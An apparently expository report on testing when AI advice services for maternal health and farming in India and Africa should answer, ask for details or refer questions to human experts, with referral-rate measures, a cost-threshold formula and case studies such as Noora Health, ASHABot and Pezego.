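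Local experts also know which messages need a person, but this knowledge is often unwritten. Nurses at Noora Health, a non-profit, answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month from Indian families on WhatsApp. In *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India*, Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) tested a model that sorts these messages. Given a list of danger signs, the model recognised 57% of emergencies. The clinicians then wrote out the rules they follow in practice, for example that reduced movement of the baby is an emergency only after the first three months of pregnancy. With these rules, the same model recognised 84%, though it also raised about twice as many false alarms.

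### The test, step by step

1. Collect questions from the service's logs, and add some on matters known to be thinly documented.
2. Have two local experts label each question separately, before they see any model's reply. They get the same information about the patient or farm as the model.
3. Settle disagreements over labels, and mark the questions on which they occurred.
4. Put the questions to the model as users would, with no hint that some of them lack information.
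5. Have someone who hasn't seen the labels sort the model's replies into the same four groups.
6. Compare the two.

The labels are:

- **Answer:** the service can safely answer now.
- **Ask for more:** a missing detail would change the answer.
- **Refer:** a person should deal with the question.
- **No settled answer:** the evidence is lacking or good local practitioners differ, so the model should say so and explain the options.

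The evaluator then calculates two rates:

missed referrals = questions labelled "refer" that the model did not refer ÷ all questions labelled "refer"

needless referrals = questions labelled "answer" or "ask for more" that the model referred ÷ all questions with those two labels

Asking and referring need separate labels because models differ in how they use them. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, gave three models the same 200 records, which showed 50 synthetic patients with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the available evidence. Each model could diagnose, ask for one more fact or pass the case to a clinician, and at least two models chose different actions in 137 cases. When the record was complete, Qwen still asked for more in half the cases, while Gemini gave a diagnosis in 92%. When it could ask, Qwen avoided some wrong diagnoses but also lost some correct ones, compared with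 a version that could only diagnose or abstain.

The evaluator should also report the rates of missed and needless referrals separately. In *MATRI*, Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot for pregnant women in India with 150 patient profiles that experts had labelled "emergency now", "same day" or "pass". They turned each profile into a question in three languages. The chatbot missed 31 of the 270 questions that called for care (11.5%) and needlessly escalated 24 of the other 180 (13.3%). It caught 97% of the immediate emergencies but only 80% of the same-day cases, so the evaluator should also report missed referrals by severity.

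At Noora, two clinicians labelled 769 real messages and agreed on 83% of them (kappa 0.63). A senior clinician decided the rest. Some of the model's apparent mistakes may therefore be cases on which clinicians disagree.

Reports from daily use are a poor substitute for such labels. Noora's nurses marked 17.8% of the system's live emergency flags as needless, but 38% of its flags in the test were wrong. Although the live messages may have been easier to classify, Jagga and colleagues warn that nurses make mistakes when they correct flags under time pressure.

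### How confident the model should be

Suppose the model's answer has a probability p of being right. A wrong answer costs W and a referral costs R, in the same unit. The average cost of answering is (1 − p) × W, so the model should refer when:

(1 − p) × W > R, or p < 1 − R ÷ W

The table measures both costs in hours of a family's time or healthy life. A visit to a clinic half an hour away takes two hours, including the wait. If the clinic is a day's walk away, the visit takes 20 waking hours over two days. (All the numbers are invented.)

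| Question | Cost of a wrong answer | Refer below this confidence: clinic nearby | Refer below this confidence: a day's walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itchy rash | 40 hours | 95% | 50% |
| Feverish child | 400 hours | 99.5% | 95% |

A model that is 60% sure about the rash should send the first family to the clinic and answer the second family's question itself. It should refer both families when the question is about the feverish child. A family's distance from the clinic is a good reason to answer minor questions, but a much weaker one when a mistake could be dangerous.

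Distance can also make a wrong answer more harmful, because a child who gets worse is a day away from help. If the harm to the distant family doubles to 800 hours, the threshold rises from 95% to 97.5%. Some families won't make the walk, so a referral should also include instructions for care at home and the signs that mean they must go.

Distance matters much less when the family can phone a nurse. If a call takes them 24 minutes, the threshold for the rash is 99% wherever they live. This formula leaves out the nurse's time, which the service has to add to R.

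The formula also assumes that the person who takes the referral is always right. If that person is wrong 5% of the time, the threshold falls by five percentage points. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Meena and colleagues, 2024) describes such an error. An Indian health worker doubted a chatbot's correct advice about when to take iron tablets and asked her supervising nurse, who confirmed her mistaken belief.

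A 95% threshold works only if the model's confidence is well calibrated, which it often isn't for local questions. The evaluator can instead try several thresholds on the labelled questions, count the missed and needless referrals at each, and choose the threshold with the lowest value of missed referrals × W + needless referrals × R.

The same calculation can help to choose between systems. Noora's published rates imply that the model with the clinicians' rules in its instructions caught 123 of 147 emergencies and raised 87 false alarms. In a second version, the model only picks out symptoms and details such as the stage of pregnancy, and ordinary software applies the rules. That version caught 119 emergencies and raised 73 false alarms. The first version is better if missing an emergency is more than 3.5 times as bad as raising a false alarm, which it surely is. But the difference could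 be due to chance, and Noora chose the second version because clinicians can trace each mistake to its cause and correct the rules themselves.

Some referrals don't need a confidence signal. *KrishokTech* (Reza, Maria and colleagues, 2026) describes a Bengali farming service that applies fixed rules before it looks anything up. It refers certain high-risk requests to a person, and if a farmer asks for a treatment without naming the crop, it asks which crop it is. Such rules are dependable for the dangers their designers anticipated, but they can't catch an emergency that nobody has listed.

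### Building questions on thinly documented matters

To find out whether a model recognises the limits of its knowledge, the evaluator needs questions that are known to lie beyond well-documented ground. Each should have a control that is similar in form but well documented:

| Type | Thinly documented | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Local disease name | A mother uses a village word for her baby's fits | She says that the baby is having seizures |
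| Unregistered pesticide | How much of this spray should I mix in a knapsack? (The product is not on the national register.) | The same question about a registered product |
| Recent guideline change | What dose should I give? (The guideline changed last month.) | A dose that has been the same for ten years |
| False premise | How do I claim the county's free bean seed? (There is no such scheme.) | The same question about a real scheme |

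Local experts are the best source for the left-hand column. Noora's clinicians have listed 745 ways patients describe 184 symptoms, including "jhatkay" for seizures. Someone should then search for each answer in English, in the local language and in the service's own documents, because a fact that seems obscure may be easy to find.

The controls also have to be as hard as the local questions, or the model may refer the local ones because they are harder. One way to check is to have ten local experts answer all the questions without reference books, then pair questions that similar numbers get right. If eight in ten extension workers know both the registered and the unregistered product, a model that does much worse on the unregistered one probably lacks documentation on it.

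The two cases in a pair can have different correct labels. The baby with fits needs a referral whichever word the mother uses, but the model should withhold a dose only for the unregistered pesticide. The evaluator should therefore compare how often the model chooses the right kind of reply, not how often it refers questions to an expert.

Removing a detail from a complete question is a good way to test whether a model asks for more information. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, had a language model delete key facts from medical exam questions and kept the originals as controls. Adding an "abstain" option to the answers generally raised the tested models' uncertainty much more than deleting the facts did. A model may therefore overlook missing information unless told it can abstain. Experts also have to relabel the altered questions, because some may still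 be answerable.

### ASHABot in Rajasthan

India has nearly a million ASHAs, community health workers with three or four weeks of initial training. ASHABot answers their questions on WhatsApp using documents that doctors have checked. If it finds no answer, it replies "I don't know" and forwards the question to several auxiliary nurse-midwives, who supervise the ASHAs and have 18 months of training. Once at least three nurses agree on an answer, ASHABot sends it to the ASHA. Doctors on the research team approve any information from the nurses' answers before it is added to the documents.

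Ramjee and colleagues tried this with 20 ASHAs and 15 nurses for 107 days in 2024. The ASHAs sent 1,612 clinical questions, and ASHABot forwarded 264 of them (16%). It sent the nurses 6,915 requests for help, or about 26 per forwarded question, and they agreed to look at 22%. Only 19 questions reached a consensus. Nurses took an average of 31 hours to reply, and a consensus answer took 59 hours to reach the ASHA, who had usually found the answer elsewhere by then.

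The nurses weren't paid for the work, and some feared that a wrong answer or an "I don't know" would count against them. They also ignored questions that were too vague, such as one about a medicine dose that didn't say whether the patient was a mother or a newborn, and ASHABot gave them no way to ask for the missing details. Under the four labels, the model should have asked for more information instead of referring these questions.

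Other questions reached the nurses because of language errors. In an earlier pilot, ASHABot answered "I don't know" to 75 of 374 questions, mainly because of faulty transcription or translation. It once translated "ASHA" as "hope", which is what the word means in Hindi. An evaluator should look for such errors before concluding that a model lacks the knowledge.

Microsoft's *How ASHABot empowers rural India's frontline health workers* later reported that the service had reached 869 ASHAs and more than 24,000 messages. It also says that nurses' answers come back "within hours" but gives no figures for this, so the measured delays are better evidence.

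Paid staff can probably respond much faster. PROMPTS, a text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers in Kenya, receives 15,000 questions a day, according to NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026). It sends the 7% that look urgent straight to a queue where a nurse can see the woman's earlier questions and phone her. That is about 1,050 messages a day for 18 nurses, who also check the quality of other replies.

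### Digital Green and Pezego

Digital Green's experts review low-confidence answers as part of the curation that produces its golden answers. Singh and colleagues report more than 25,000 reviewed question-answer pairs from India, Kenya, Ethiopia and Nigeria, which is fewer than 2% of the over 1.5 million questions the service has handled. The corrected answers help later farmers, but the process they describe has no step for sending a correction to the farmer who asked, and they don't say how long a review takes.

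Pezego, the Ghanaian system, is designed so that a farmer reports a pest through an app, a model drafts advice, and software checks the draft against the pesticide register. An extension officer from the area then approves or edits the draft before the farmer gets it. The system stores approved advice and reuses it for later reports that are similar enough, without generating a new draft.

In a simulation with 1,240 reports, Li and colleagues found that Pezego could reuse stored advice for 60% of them. The slowest replies took about 13 seconds, compared with 29 seconds for a version without stored advice. Those times cover only the software, not how long farmers would wait for an officer. Before Pezego, most officers needed between two hours and a day to give a recommendation.

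### Scarce experts, old answers and impatient users

The strongest objection to all these systems is that the experts are already too busy. Each officer in the Ghanaian pilot supports 1,481 farmers on average. If every farmer sent two reports in a five-month season and the system reused advice for 60% of the reports, an officer would have about eight drafts to check every day, which would take 80 minutes at ten minutes each.

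A service can reduce experts' workload by asking them for decisions that each cover many questions. Noora's clinicians have added 48 rules since June 2026, and each rule applies to every later message that fits it. Before launching ASHABot, the team tested it on 197 common questions, found that it couldn't answer 76, and added documents on those topics. Asking users for missing details before forwarding a question would also have saved the nurses time.

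Testing takes experts' time too, particularly for rare emergencies. Even with 147 emergencies in Noora's test, the true share the system catches could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 87%. If only 7% of messages were urgent, a random sample would need about 2,100 messages to include 147 emergencies. Oversampling messages that look urgent would take less of the experts' time, but the evaluator would also need to check a random sample of the rest.

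Experts' answers also go out of date, and Collis and colleagues found that obtaining and checking documents for the farming services in Kenya and Bihar was still slow manual work. Stored advice can spread an outdated answer quickly. Pezego reuses advice only if the crop, pest and growth stage match, and then calculates:

score = 0.6 × match of location + 0.4 × similarity of the descriptions

It needs a score of at least 0.83. If the location matches perfectly, a similarity of 0.58 is enough. The age of the advice does not affect the score. A safer design would give every stored answer a review date and withdraw the answer whenever the register or guideline it relies on changes. This is easier with documents or rules than with a model trained on experts' answers, because the model may need retraining. Noora decided against training a model on its labels partly for that reason.

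Users may also leave if the service keeps sending them elsewhere. ASHAs trusted ASHABot more because it admitted when it didn't know, which is mildly reassuring. But those health workers could ask a nurse or look in a handbook, and a farmer who has neither option may give up. The evaluator can count this risk as part of the time lost to a referral. If 2% of users abandon the service after a referral, and it would have saved each of them 100 hours, the average loss per referral rises by two hours. For the family with the rash and a clinic nearby, that lowers the threshold from 95% to 90%.

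Referring a question to an expert can affect how they answer it. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians told that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians without a model. They may have taken the abstention as a sign that there was little to find. A service could test for this effect by sending its nurses a question, telling only half of them that the model was unsure, and comparing the two groups' answers.
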